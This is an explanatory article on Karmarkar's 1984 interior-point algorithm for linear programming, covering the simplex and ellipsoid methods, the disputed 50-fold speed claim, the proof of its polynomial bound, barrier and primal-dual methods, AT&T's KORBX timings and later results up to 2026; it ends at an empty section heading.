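# Karmarkar's 1984 interior-point method and algorithmic progress in linear programming

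## Linear programming before 1984 and what Karmarkar announced

In 1984 Narendra Karmarkar, a 28-year-old mathematician at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, presented an algorithm for solving linear programs. A linear program (LP) is the problem of maximizing or minimizing a linear function of many variables while satisfying a set of linear equations and inequalities. Such problems arise when people have to divide scarce resources among competing uses. Gleick (1984), reporting on the algorithm in the *New York Times*, mentioned airlines deciding where each plane should refuel and Exxon deciding how to spread its crude oil among refineries.

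Karmarkar published a proof that set an upper limit on the algorithm's worst-case running time. He also claimed that his program was far faster than the simplex method, the standard approach since 1947, and the commonly repeated figure was a factor of about 50. He would not fully disclose the program, the test problems or the running times behind that claim. Linear programming has since become a common example in arguments about how much of computing's progress comes from better algorithms and how much from faster machines, including arguments about the pace of AI.

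### A linear program with two variables

Suppose a workshop makes tables and chairs. A table earns $30 and a chair $20. Each table takes two planks and one hour of labour, each chair takes one plank and two hours, and the workshop has 100 planks and 80 hours a week. Write x for the number of tables and y for the number of chairs. The linear program is then:

- maximise 30x + 20y
- subject to 2x + y ≤ 100 (planks)
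- x + 2y ≤ 80 (hours)
- x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

On a graph of x and y, each inequality rules out every point on one side of a straight line. The points that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible region, which here is a four-sided figure with corners at (0, 0), (50, 0), (40, 20) and (0, 40).

All the plans that earn the same profit lie on one straight line, such as 30x + 20y = 600, and the lines for higher profits are parallel to it and further from the origin. As the line moves outward, the last point of the region it touches is the corner (40, 20), where the profit is $1,600. With other prices, the line might last touch the region along a whole side. Every point on that side would then be optimal, including its two corners, so some corner is always optimal.

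The same holds with thousands of variables. If the feasible region is bounded, it is a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions whose corners are called vertices. There are finitely many vertices to examine, but far too many to list. With 25 non-negative variables and 25 further constraints, each vertex corresponds to a choice of 25 of the 50 inequalities that hold exactly, and there are about 126 trillion such choices.

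### The simplex method and its worst case

George Dantzig's simplex method, which dates from 1947, moves from vertex to vertex along the edges of the feasible region, taking only edges that improve the objective. In the workshop example, it starts at (0, 0) with no profit. A table adds $30 and a chair $20, so Dantzig's rule, which picks the variable with the largest coefficient, chooses tables. The method moves along the horizontal axis until the planks run out at (50, 0), for a profit of $1,500. It then follows the plank limit, where each extra chair adds $20 but means making half a table fewer, which loses $15. At (40, 20) the hours run out as well. The next edge, towards (0, 40), would lose a net $20 for every table given up, so the method stops. Schrijver notes in *The New Linear Programming Method of Karmarkar* that any vertex that is not optimal has a better neighbour, so (40, 20) is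 optimal.

In practice, the simplex method usually takes few steps. According to the course notes *CSC 445/545 Notes 1.6*, Dantzig reported in 1963 that problems with m constraints usually took fewer than 3m/2 steps and rarely took 3m, at least for the small problems of the time (m below 50). Gleick wrote that by 1984 the method was efficient enough for most problems with up to 15,000 or 20,000 variables.

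Victor Klee and George Minty showed in 1972 that the simplex method can visit every vertex of the feasible region before reaching the best one. Their examples are distorted cubes. The handout *Klee Minty* works through a three-variable case: maximise 4x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, where x₁ ≤ 5, 4x₁ + x₂ ≤ 25, 8x₁ + 4x₂ + x₃ ≤ 125, and no variable is negative. Starting from the origin, Dantzig's rule raises x₁ first because 4 is the largest coefficient. The method goes on to visit all eight vertices, and the objective rises from 0 through 20, 30, 50, 75, 95 and 105 to 125. The best vertex, (0, 0, 125), is adjacent to the origin, so raising x₃ first would have reached it in one step.

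With n variables, the distorted cube has 2^n vertices, and the simplex method visits all of them under this rule. For 50 variables that is about 10^15 vertices, which would take about 36 years at a million steps per second. Changing the rule does not help much. Gärtner, Henk and Ziegler observe in *Randomized simplex algorithms on Klee-Minty cubes* that variations on the construction defeat virtually every deterministic rule for choosing the next edge.

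Ronald Graham, the director of mathematical sciences at Bell Labs, told Gleick that "you had to work hard to produce these examples". Karl-Heinz Borgwardt had given this view theoretical support in 1982 by proving that one version of the simplex method is fast on average in a certain probabilistic model. The Japanese operations researcher Tone (1985), in *Karmarkarの新LP解法 (1)* ("Karmarkar's new LP method"), found such results a little unpersuasive because an average depends on which population of problems one assumes. Schrijver's reason for wanting a guarantee was more practical, since the mix of problems that people need to solve may change.

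### Polynomial time and the ellipsoid method

Theorists look for a guarantee of polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. When n is 50, a bound of n^3 is 125,000, while a bound of 2^n is about 10^15. For a linear program, the input size includes L, the number of bits needed to write the problem down. The workshop's limit of 100 planks takes seven bits, and a limit of a million would take twenty.

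By a stricter standard, an algorithm is strongly polynomial if the number of arithmetic operations it needs is at most a polynomial in the numbers of variables and constraints, whatever L is. Wayne (2007), in *Linear Programming*, gives the example of Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook way of solving simultaneous equations. It takes on the order of n^3 operations however many digits the coefficients have. When the numbers get longer, an algorithm that is polynomial only in the weaker sense may need more operations, and each operation may also take longer.

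Before 1979 nobody knew whether linear programming met even the weaker standard. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Khachiyan then showed that it did, using the ellipsoid method, which other researchers had devised for nonlinear problems. The method searches for any point that satisfies a set of inequalities, and a standard result called duality turns the search for an optimum into a search of this kind. The method starts with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, large enough to contain the whole feasible region. If the centre satisfies every constraint, the search is over. Otherwise, the feasible region lies entirely on one side of a plane through the centre. The method keeps that half of the ellipsoid, draws the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it, and repeats.

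Each round shrinks the ellipsoid's volume by a factor of roughly e^(1/2n). In Wayne's outline of the proof, the starting volume is at most 2^(cnL), for some constant c, and a non-empty region has a volume of at least 2^(−cnL) once the constraints are slightly loosened. The method therefore needs on the order of n^2 L rounds, which is polynomial but slow. With 100 variables, a round removes about half a per cent of the volume, so halving it takes some 140 rounds, and the starting volume can be enormous. Schrijver adds that the calculations require very high precision. The simplex method runs quickly on ordinary problems despite its poor worst-case bound, but the ellipsoid method usually takes about as many steps as its bound allows, and Wayne advises students not to implement it.

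Whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm remained an open question for much longer. Natura (2026) still treated it as unsolved in February 2026, in *Circuit Diameter of Polyhedra is Strongly Polynomial*. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recounts that OpenAI released such an algorithm on 24 November 2026, along with a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture was that any two vertices of a polytope are joined by a path of polynomially many edges. Since it is false, a simplex method that moves strictly from vertex to vertex cannot run in polynomial time, however well it chooses its edges. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, points out that working simplex codes are not this strict, because they slightly perturb the constraints or costs. She and her colleagues had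 already shown that simplex methods with perturbed constraints can run in polynomial time.

### The announcement

In early 1984, users of linear programming still relied on the simplex method, which was fast in practice but had no polynomial-time guarantee. The ellipsoid method had that guarantee but was impractical. At the end of April, at the Association for Computing Machinery's Symposium on Theory of Computing in Washington, Karmarkar presented an algorithm that moves through the inside of the feasible region. His symposium paper, *A New Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Linear Programming* (Karmarkar, 1984), gives a worst-case running time of the order of n^3.5 L^2, against n^6 L^2 for the ellipsoid method. The paper reports no timings, but its section on performance in practice explains how a program could save work, for instance by exploiting the many zeros in real problems.

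Few people noticed at first. According to Tone, the news reached a wider audience through Gina Kolata's article in the 21 September issue of *Science*. Tone was visiting the University of Texas, where the operations researcher Abraham Charnes showed him the article and told him to be careful with it, because Kolata's earlier report on Khachiyan had given the impression that the simplex method was now unnecessary. The paper itself was hard to obtain. At the University of California, Los Angeles, a colleague gave Tone a copy with only the odd-numbered pages. The *New York Times* ran Gleick's story on its front page on 19 November, and the journal *Combinatorica* published a substantially revised version of *A New Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Linear Programming* in December. According to Schrijver, that version had no computational details either.

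Accounts of the speed claim differed slightly. Schrijver records it as about 50 times faster than the simplex method "for the largest problems evaluated". *Science* reported that the new method solved a problem with 5,000 variables 50 times faster than IBM's code. A version that circulated in January 1985 on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups, named the IBM package as MPSX/370 and claimed a speedup of "more than a factor of 50 on problems with several thousand variables". Gleick gave no figure and wrote only that the early versions appeared "many times faster", with an advantage that grew on harder problems. The accounts that give details for the figure compare one program with one commercial package on large problems, which is a much narrower claim than a general one about the two methods. In 1986 the article *Karmarkar's Linear Programming Algorithm*, in the journal *Interfaces*,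 attributed the stir in the press mainly to reports of "50 times faster" on large problems.

Karmarkar's algorithm excited many people. Graham, a Bell Labs director and so not a neutral party, called it "a path-breaking result". Richard Karp of Berkeley was surprised that it had such practical importance, since it might have been a curiosity like the ellipsoid method. László Babai of the University of Chicago was struck that the theoretical and practical advances had arrived together. American Airlines had begun working with Karmarkar, and Exxon was studying the algorithm.

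Dantzig was more careful, telling Gleick that the algorithm was "a remarkable theoretical result" with a lot of promise, but that theory and practice were separate matters and "the results are not all in yet". Tone, writing at the end of November 1984, was sure that the algorithm beat the ellipsoid method but thought it unknown whether it beat the simplex method. The Amsterdam computer scientist Vitanyi (1985) replied on Usenet, in *Re: Karmarkar algorithm*, that the claim covered some specific problems and that the algorithm might run better only on those.

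The committee that gave Karmarkar the 1984 Lanchester Prize, an award for work in operations research, also judged the method's theoretical importance separately from its speed. In its citation, which is on INFORMS's page *Narendra Karmarkar*, the committee honoured the paper as a contribution to the theory "whatever the eventual verdict" on speed. On speed, it made what it called a very conservative claim, that the method held considerable promise as an alternative to the simplex method for certain classes of large, sparse problems.

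Doubt turned into irritation in August 1985, when some 800 researchers met at MIT for the International Symposium on Mathematical Programming. Karmarkar gave a few comparisons and again withheld the details. E.M.L. Beale, a pioneer of commercial linear programming, told the *Boston Globe*, "I habitually mistrust all secret mathematics." Karmarkar told the audience that mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof but not about computational experiments. Many listeners disputed this on the spot, and Schrijver sided with them. Researchers customarily supplied the program, the test data, the type of computer, the output and the running time, so that others could repeat the experiment. Schrijver allowed that Karmarkar might have respectable reasons for holding back, since Bell Labs owned the code, but thought that Karmarkar should then have been equally reserved in his claims.

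A factor of 50 is a ratio of two running times, each of which depends on the problems chosen and the quality of the program. The Lanchester committee noted that the running time of Karmarkar's method depends heavily on how the program carries out the main calculation in each step. Other researchers could write their own code from the published paper, and researchers at MIT said they could not reproduce his results. But a slow program could not refute his claim, because the one at Bell Labs might have been better written.

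## How the algorithm works and what has been proved

Bell Labs kept its program secret, but the symposium paper describes the algorithm in enough detail to run it by hand on a small example. The algorithm builds on the fact that a linear function is easy to minimise over a ball. The minimum is the point reached by moving from the centre to the surface in the direction of steepest decrease. Suppose the current point is the centre of a ball inside the polytope, and a ball ν times as wide, with the same centre, contains the whole polytope. Because the objective is linear, the best point of the large ball improves on the centre by exactly ν times as much as the best point of the small ball. No point of the polytope is better than the best point of the large ball, so moving to the best point of the small ball closes at least 1/ν of the gap between the current value and the optimum.

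This guarantee is almost useless near the boundary of the polytope, because only a tiny ball fits around the current point and ν is very large. Karmarkar therefore changed the coordinates before every step to put the current point back in the middle.

### One step, with an example

The algorithm works on linear programs in a special form:

- minimise c·x
- subject to Ax = 0
- x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = 1, with no xⱼ negative

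The last line defines the standard simplex, which is a triangle for three variables and a tetrahedron for four. (It shares only its name with the simplex method.) The form also requires the centre of the simplex, where every coordinate is 1/n, to satisfy Ax = 0, and the minimum of c·x to be 0.

Any linear program can be converted to this form. If no starting point is available for constraints Ax = b, for instance, one can pick any positive x₀, add a variable λ, and require Ax − b = λ(Ax₀ − b). The point x₀ with λ = 1 satisfies this equation, and the original constraints have a solution exactly when λ can reach 0. If the minimum is unknown, the algorithm starts with a guess and corrects it based on its progress.

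From a current point a = (a₁, …, aₙ), one step goes as follows:

1. Divide each coordinate xⱼ by aⱼ, then rescale so that the coordinates again sum to 1. This projective map keeps straight lines straight, sends the simplex to itself and puts a at its centre.
2. Multiply each cost cⱼ by aⱼ to get the objective in the new coordinates, and project this vector onto the directions that respect the constraints.
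3. From the centre, move against the projected vector by a distance αr. Here r = 1/√(n(n − 1)) is the radius of the largest sphere that fits inside the simplex, and α = 1/4.
4. Undo the map by multiplying each coordinate by aⱼ and rescaling the sum to 1.

The smallest sphere containing the simplex has radius (n − 1)r, so ν is at most n − 1, no matter how close a was to the boundary.

A simple example is to minimise x₁ subject to x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ = 0. Since the coordinates sum to 1, x₂ must be 1/3, and the feasible region is the line segment from (2/3, 1/3, 0) to the optimum at (0, 1/3, 2/3). The algorithm starts at (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is already the centre, so the map changes nothing. The projected objective points along (1, 0, −1). With r = 1/√6 ≈ 0.408, the step has length r/4 ≈ 0.102, which reduces x₁ by 0.072 and increases x₃ by the same amount. The new point is about (0.261, 0.333, 0.406).

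The second step needs the map, which changes the constraint to 0.261x₁ − 0.667x₂ + 0.406x₃ = 0 in the new coordinates. A step of the same length leads from the centre to (0.257, 0.344, 0.400). Multiplying by the old coordinates gives (0.067, 0.115, 0.162), and dividing by the sum gives (0.195, 0.333, 0.472). The objective has fallen from 0.333 to 0.261 and then to 0.195. Later steps each cut it by about a third, so x₁ reaches a millionth of its starting value after 36 steps but never reaches 0. The simplex method would solve this problem in at most one step, since the region has only two vertices.

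### Why the number of steps is polynomial

The ball argument does not finish the proof, because the map in the first step of the list distorts the objective. In the new coordinates c·x is a ratio of two linear functions, and progress measured there does not carry over directly. Karmarkar therefore measures progress with a potential function:

f(x) = Σ ln(c·x / xⱼ) = n ln(c·x) − Σ ln xⱼ

The first term of the potential f falls as the objective falls. The second grows without limit as any coordinate approaches zero, so a low potential requires a good objective value without reaching the boundary too early. The map only adds a constant to f, so a fall in the potential is the same size in either set of coordinates. The objective itself may rise in some steps.

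To bound the fall in the potential, Karmarkar considers a step of length αr from the centre towards the optimum and shows that it would lower the potential by at least ln(1 + α), which is 0.223 for α = 1/4. The optimum's location is unknown, so the algorithm instead minimises the linear function c'·x over the small ball, where c' is the rescaled cost vector. The sum of the logarithms hardly varies close to the centre, so this substitution reduces the fall by at most β²/(1 − β), where β = α√(n/(n − 1)). Subtracting this from ln(1 + α) gives the guaranteed fall, δ.

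The paper sets δ to 1/8. Its formula reaches that value only when n is at least 8, and gives about 0.09 for n = 3. This slip does not affect the argument, which works with any positive constant. In the example, the potential starts at 0 and falls to −0.684 after one step and −1.420 after two, far more than the proof guarantees.

The step count then follows in a few lines. After k steps the potential has fallen by at least kδ. Because no coordinate exceeds 1, the second term of f can account for at most n ln n of that fall, and the objective must account for the rest:

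ln(c·x / c·a₀) ≤ ln n − kδ/n

Here a₀ is the starting point. The algorithm therefore needs on the order of n(q + ln n) steps to shrink the objective by a factor of 2^q. An exact solution requires q proportional to L, since the objective values of two vertices can differ by as little as 2^(−O(L)) without being equal. Once the current point's objective value is closer to the optimum than that, a standard rounding procedure finds an optimal vertex. The total is O(nL) steps. A user who needs only a fixed accuracy can stop much earlier, after a number of steps that does not depend on L.

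Karmarkar also gives a version of the bound that explains why examples like Klee and Minty's don't make his algorithm take exponentially many steps. Let R be the difference between the best and worst objective values at the vertices, divided by the difference between the best and the next best. The number of steps grows as n ln R. If the vertex values are evenly spaced, the simplex method's steps may grow in proportion to R, which can be exponentially large.

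### The cost of a step

Nearly all the computation in each step goes into the projection, which requires solving a system of linear equations with the matrix AD²Aᵀ, where D is the diagonal matrix of the current coordinates. Solving the system from scratch at each step would take on the order of n³ operations, but A never changes and D changes only a little from one step to the next.

The paper's faster version keeps an approximate copy of D and, apart from a common scaling factor, updates an entry only when its square is off by more than a factor of two. Each update changes AD²Aᵀ by a rank-one matrix, the product of one column and one row, so a standard formula can correct the inverse in about n^2 operations instead of n^3. Updates are rare because every step stays inside a small ball, which limits the sum of the squares of the relative changes to a constant. The relative changes in a step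 therefore add up to at most a constant times √n, and an entry must accumulate a fixed amount of change before it is updated. On average, a step needs about √n updates and so takes O(n^2.5) operations.

The algorithm takes O(nL) steps, for a total of O(n^3.5 L) operations. Each operation needs O(L) bits of precision, which adds the second factor of L in the published bound. The ellipsoid method's bound of n^6 L^2 is larger by a factor of n^2.5, or about 3 × 10^7 for a problem with 1,000 variables.

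That number is a ratio of two upper bounds, not a measured speedup, and the bound for the ellipsoid method was loose. When a problem has about as many constraints as variables, one round of the ellipsoid method takes on the order of n^2 operations, so its n^2 L rounds take on the order of n^4 L. Karmarkar's bound is lower than that by a factor of only √n, or about 32 at n = 1,000. More importantly, the ellipsoid method usually needs about as many rounds as its bound allows, whereas Karmarkar's method took 36 steps on the small example above, where the proof allows about 500. Karmarkar also pointed out that a program could take longer steps by measuring the distance to the actual boundary instead of using r, and that later steps in his method compensate for rounding errors, which accumulate in the ellipsoid method.

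### The barrier method behind it

Karmarkar distinguished his algorithm from older penalty methods, which he criticized for mixing the objective and the penalty in "ad hoc" proportions. In 1986 Philip Gill, Walter Murray, Michael Saunders, John Tomlin and Margaret Wright showed in *Mathematical Programming* that his algorithm was equivalent to a penalty method with a particular proportion.

A logarithmic barrier method replaces the requirement that no variable be negative with a penalty, minimising c·x − μ Σ ln xⱼ subject to the equations. The penalty −ln xⱼ grows without limit as xⱼ approaches zero, so the minimum always lies in the interior. It is well away from the boundary when the weight μ is large, and moves to the optimum of the linear program as μ shrinks towards zero. For each μ, Newton's method approximates the function with a quadratic and moves towards the quadratic's minimum.

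Gill and his colleagues compared Newton's direction for the barrier method with Karmarkar's direction. Both calculations rescale the variables by the current point x and project the rescaled costs cⱼxⱼ onto the solutions of ADp = 0, where D is the diagonal matrix with the entries of x. The projected vector is p. If the barrier method uses the weight μ = x·p, the two directions coincide, and if the step lengths also match, the two methods visit the same points. The projective map, the most unusual part of the 1984 paper, therefore in effect selects a value of μ at each step.

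This connected the new algorithm to work that was up to thirty years old. The Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch had proposed logarithmic barriers in the mid-1950s, and Anthony Fiacco and Garth McCormick had developed barrier methods into a general theory of nonlinear optimization in a 1968 book. Interest then waned, partly because the equations in Newton's method become more sensitive to numerical error as μ shrinks. In 1967 the Soviet mathematician I. I. Dikin had published an even closer method, now called affine scaling. It divides each variable by its current value, as Karmarkar's algorithm does, then steps inside a ball without first rescaling the variables to sum to 1. Dikin proved in 1974 that the method converges, but he did not prove a polynomial bound. Hardly anyone noticed his work until several American groups reinvented the method in the mid-1980s while looking for a simpler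 version of Karmarkar's algorithm.

So an interior route to the optimum was not new in 1984, and neither was the logarithmic penalty. What nobody had done before was to prove that such a method solves linear programs in polynomial time. The potential function made that proof possible. (Whether the older work also counted against AT&T's patent is a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

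### Better bounds and their limits

The barrier view soon led to a better guarantee. As μ falls, the minimum of the barrier function follows a smooth curve, called the central path, through the interior to an optimal solution. In 1988 James Renegar analysed a method that stays close to this path. Each step multiplies μ by about 1 − c/√n, where c is a constant, and a single Newton step then returns the method close to the path. The method therefore needs O(√n L) steps instead of O(nL). With 1,000 variables, the bound is lower by a factor of about 32. Other researchers proved the same bound for primal-dual methods, the kind that later codes adopted. Work since then has mostly reduced the computation the steps require. Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song showed in 2019 that solving a linear program to a given accuracy takes little more time than multiplying two n-by-n matrices.

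All these bounds depend on L or on the accuracy required, and for standard barrier methods that dependence is unavoidable. In 2018 Xavier Allamigeon, Pascal Benchimol, Stéphane Gaubert and Michael Joswig constructed linear programs with 2r variables and 3r + 1 inequalities on which logarithmic barrier methods take on the order of 2^r steps. The central path in these examples bends so often that no short sequence of straight steps can stay near it. This is consistent with the O(√n L) bound because the coefficients are so large that L is also exponential in r. But a strongly polynomial algorithm would have to finish in a number of steps polynomial in r however large the coefficients were, so these methods are not strongly polynomial. In 2022 Allamigeon, Gaubert and Nicolas Vandame extended the result to every self-concordant barrier, the broad class of penalties to which the standard theory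 applies.

Straight line complexity, the number of straight segments needed to follow the central path, has since become a measure of a problem's difficulty. As late as October 2026, *Solving Classes of Linear Programs with Strongly Polynomial Straight Line Complexity* (2026) still addressed only particular classes of problems in the search for strongly polynomial algorithms.

### The results of November 2026

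OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm answered the general question a month later, on 24 November 2026. An unnamed internal model produced the algorithm, and OpenAI released the paper alongside eight other manuscripts. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, the algorithm is deterministic, meaning it makes no random choices. It solves the ninth problem on Stephen Smale's list of major open problems in mathematics, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the main claims.

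Faisal also calls the algorithm a faster way to solve linear programs, but this does not follow from the polynomial bound. The polynomial could be far too large for the algorithm to compete with existing codes, as happened with the ellipsoid method, which has a weaker guarantee.

It is less clear whether the new algorithm is an interior-point method, the kind Karmarkar made popular, and Faisal does not classify it. The lower bounds of 2018 and 2022 rule out the most obvious design, a method that stays close to the central path of a barrier all the way to the optimum. They do not rule out an algorithm that departs from the path, or one that calls an interior-point method as a subroutine on a series of simpler problems. Éva Tardos did something similar to the second in 1986. She used an ordinary polynomial-time solver on problems with rounded numbers and obtained a running time that depends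 on the entries of A but not on the costs or the right-hand sides.

The polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which OpenAI disproved the same day, developed from a stricter conjecture. In 1957 Warren Hirsch suggested that on a polytope with n facets (flat sides) in d dimensions, a path of at most n − d edges joins any two vertices. Francisco Santos disproved this in 2010, but Huiberts notes that Santos's polytope exceeded the limit by only about 5 per cent, so a polynomial limit remained plausible. Kalai ran an open online collaboration that year to settle the polynomial version, but it failed. OpenAI's disproof holds even if a single step may cross a face of low dimension instead of following an edge.

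Huiberts accepts the disproof because it has a Lean certificate, but she expects it to have little practical effect. One reason is that the smallest polytope in the construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, a figure she got by asking an AI. Her more important reason is that real simplex codes perturb the problem and so do not follow its exact edges. In 2025, she and her colleagues published a polynomial-time proof for perturbed constraints. It assumes sensibly scaled data, random shifts of the bounds and a solver that tolerates slight violations of the constraints, as commercial solvers do. Since the disproof rules out a polynomial bound without shifting, Huiberts concludes that perturbing the bounds provably speeds up the simplex method.

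## How fast it was in practice, and AT&T's product and patent

Researchers outside Bell Labs soon wrote programs from the published paper. Saltzman (1994), in *Square root algorithm patent*, a collection of Usenet posts mostly from about 1991, recalls that several of these programs achieved half of what Karmarkar had promised. They needed as few steps as he had predicted, but each step took a lot of computation. Bell Labs had the same trouble. According to one of its abstracts, *Use of the Cholesky Factorization in the Karmarkar Algorithm*, a general program for the original algorithm takes "prohibitively long" on very large problems.

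Shanno (2012), in *Who Invented the Interior-Point Method?*, recalls Karmarkar telling the 1985 MIT symposium that his algorithm would be 50 or 100 times faster than the best simplex codes. At the next symposium, in Tokyo in 1988, a speaker from Karmarkar's group still reported running tens to hundreds of times faster than MINOS, a simplex code from Stanford, on fairly large problems. The source for the Tokyo claim is Maeda, an audience member who admits in *カーマーカー法の観客席から* ("From the spectators' seats of the Karmarkar method") to having followed less than half of the English.

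### Making each step cheap

Each step requires solving a system of equations with the matrix AD²Aᵀ. Most entries of A are zero in real problems, because a typical constraint involves only a few variables, and AD²Aᵀ is usually sparse too. The standard technique, Cholesky factorization, writes AD²Aᵀ as a triangular matrix times its transpose, and the program then solves the equations by substitution. But the factorization creates non-zero entries where AD²Aᵀ had zeros, a problem known as fill-in.

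The amount of fill-in depends on the order of the constraints. Suppose that one of 1,000 constraints shares a variable with each of the others, which share none among themselves. Eliminating that constraint first links all the others and fills the triangular factor completely, with 500,500 entries. Eliminating it last leaves only 1,999. Engineers developed good ordering rules in the 1970s and early 1980s for problems such as structural analysis. These rules suit interior-point methods particularly well because D changes from step to step while the pattern of non-zeros stays the same. The program can therefore choose the order and plan the factorization once, before the first step, as *Data structures and programming techniques for the implementation of Karmarkar's Algorithm* (Adler, Karmarkar and colleagues, 1989) describes. Saltzman considers this the key to fast iterations, and it was missing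 from the 1984 paper.

### Timings against simplex codes

From 1985, researchers could test their codes on a public collection of linear programs, which David Gay distributed by email through the Netlib software library. In *An Implementation of Karmarkar's Algorithm for Linear Programming* (1989), Adler, Karmarkar and colleagues tested a version of affine scaling on standard problems. They reported that it "compares favorably" with MINOS 4.0, a much milder claim than a 50-fold speedup.

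AT&T's own published timings are more informative. Cheng, Houck and colleagues (1989), in *The AT&T KORBX System*, ran the company's commercial code, KORBX, and MINOS 5.1 on the same computer. The test set had 33 problems, including all 26 Netlib problems with at least 5,000 non-zero coefficients. A selection follows, with an asterisk for problems from outside Netlib:

| Problem | Non-zeros in A | Non-zeros in factor | MINOS (seconds) | KORBX, one processor (seconds) | Ratio |
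|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ship04l | 6,332 | 4,296 | 26 | 30 | 0.9 |
| fffff800 | 6,227 | 18,503 | 82 | 80 | 1.0 |
| 25fv47 | 10,400 | 35,456 | 1,545 | 107 | 14 |
| pilots | 43,167 | 226,172 | 15,047 | 1,100 | 14 |
| greenbea | 30,877 | 52,727 | 14,759 | 444 | 33 |
| ken9* | 25,474 | 51,951 | 33,148 | 349 | 95 |
| jim100* | 61,976 | 34,958 | 27,891 | 205 | 136 |

The median ratio of MINOS's running time to KORBX's was about 3 on the Netlib problems. KORBX's advantage grew with problem size. The ratio never exceeded 3.5 on the twelve smallest problems, but ranged from 11 to 33 on the four Netlib problems with more than 20,000 non-zeros. Sparsity also mattered, since the best ratio came from jim100, the largest problem both codes solved, which has a very sparse factor for its size. The ratio was only 14 for pilots, whose factor fills in heavily. MINOS failed on two other problems, one of which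 was too large for it. KORBX solved that problem, but took more than nine hours on one processor because the factor had 3.3 million non-zeros.

KORBX on one processor was more than 50 times faster than MINOS only on ken9 and jim100, and even those ratios depended heavily on the choice of MINOS as the rival. The ken9 problem concerns routing several commodities through a network. On three similar problems, Cheng and colleagues also timed a simplex code specialised for such networks, and KORBX was only about 5 to 6 times faster. KORBX also had an advantage over MINOS because its programmers had written critical routines in assembly language to exploit the machine's vector hardware, which can speed up a calculation up to fourfold. MINOS gained almost nothing from that hardware.

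Cheng and colleagues also report on MPSX, the IBM package that the original claim concerned. KORBX used all eight of its processors, while MPSX ran on an IBM 3090 mainframe. On AT&T's ten-year plan for undersea cables and satellite circuits in the Pacific, KORBX took 18 minutes and MPSX took 76. On an airline's problem, KORBX took 23 minutes and MPSX took 500, a ratio of 22. But the airline had its own procedure for finding a good starting solution, which cut MPSX's time by at least a factor of six and so reduced KORBX's advantage to less than a factor of four. In some cases MPSX never finished. On a bond-trading problem that KORBX solved in 12 minutes, MPSX was still at its starting vertex after two hours and 100,000 steps. This can happen when many constraints meet at one vertex, so that the simplex method keeps exchanging constraints without moving.

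A 50-fold speedup was therefore possible on some large, sparse problems, particularly against a general-purpose simplex code that handled them badly, but the figure was far too high as a general comparison of the two methods. It also did not hold against better simplex codes. By 1991, according to Saltzman, the best simplex and interior-point codes were regularly overtaking each other, with each ahead on different kinds and sizes of problem. Karmarkar's challenge had revived work on the simplex method.

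### Primal-dual barrier codes

None of the three families of methods in KORBX was the projective method of 1984, which, as far as Shanno knows, nobody has ever implemented successfully. The primal-dual family prevailed. It uses both the original linear program and a companion program called its dual. For the workshop that makes tables and chairs, the dual sets a price on each plank and each hour of labour. It minimises the total value of the stock, provided that the inputs to a table are worth at least $30 and those to a chair at least $20. At $13.33 a plank and $3.33 an hour, the stock is worth $1,600, which equals the maximum profit. For any other valid plan and prices, the gap between the profit and the value of the stock limits how far either can be from optimal.

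A primal-dual method improves the plan and the prices together. It pairs each variable xⱼ with a dual slack sⱼ, the amount by which the inputs to product j are worth more than its profit. At the optimum, xⱼsⱼ = 0 for every pair. The barrier version asks for xⱼsⱼ = μ instead and then shrinks μ. One step goes as follows:

1. Set μ to a fraction of the current average of the products xⱼsⱼ.
2. Apply Newton's method to the equations xⱼsⱼ = μ together with the constraints of both problems. This takes one factorization of a matrix AD²Aᵀ, where the diagonal entries of D² are now xⱼ/sⱼ.
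3. Move in the resulting direction, stopping just short of the boundary.

This removed the need to convert the problem to Karmarkar's special form or to guess the optimal value. The average product also gives a sensible value for μ, which Fiacco and McCormick had found hard to choose in the 1960s. The starting point may violate the constraints, because the method can reduce the violations and the gap together. In practice a few dozen steps are usually enough, and the number grows only slowly with the size of the problem, so the total time depends mostly on how long one sparse factorization takes.

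Irvin Lustig, Roy Marsten and David Shanno wrote the best-known early code of this kind, OB1. In autumn 1989 they presented a comparison of OB1 with the KORBX timings that AT&T had just published. Shanno, who is hardly a neutral witness, writes that it "was not favorable to KORBX". Saltzman, writing in 1991, also thought that independent developers had produced far better results than AT&T, and saw successful codes converging on the primal-dual method.

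### What the simplex method does better

The simplex method restarts quickly after a small change to the problem. Suppose the workshop has found its best plan, 40 tables and 20 chairs, and then learns that it can sell only 35 tables. The old plan is no longer allowed, but the old prices are still valid for the dual. A variant called the dual simplex method starts from those prices and reaches the new optimum, 35 tables and 22.5 chairs, in one step. A barrier method cannot start from the old optimum, because that point lies on the boundary, where the logarithmic penalty is infinite. It usually must return to the interior and repeat most of its work.

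Quick restarts matter most for mixed-integer programs (MIPs), in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the solution calls for 22.5 chairs, the solver splits the problem into one with at most 22 chairs and one with at least 23, solves both, and keeps splitting where necessary. This can produce thousands of linear programs, each slightly different from the one before. Rothberg (2026) explains in *Using a MIP Solver as a PDHG-Based MIP Heuristic* that the solver from his company, Gurobi, typically uses the dual simplex method to re-solve them.

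The simplex method also always ends at a vertex. If tables earned $20 and chairs $10, every plan on the edge from (50, 0) to (40, 20) would be optimal, and a barrier method would end somewhere in the middle of that edge. A vertex has more variables exactly at their limits, which makes it more precise, more compact to store and easier to restart from. Solvers therefore usually follow a barrier run with crossover, which pushes variables to their limits one by one until it reaches a vertex, then finishes with simplex steps. A Bell Labs paper on a related idea, *Early Stopping Heuristics that Compute Optimal Solutions for Interior-Point Linear Programming Algorithms* (1988), describes how to identify the inequalities that may be slack at the optimum and compute an exact solution from them, often with little extra computation.

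Benchmarks do not always include crossover time. *H-PDLP* (2026), for example, timed Gurobi's barrier code with crossover switched off. That makes for a fair comparison with methods that do not produce vertices either, but it understates the solution time for users who need a vertex.

### The KORBX system

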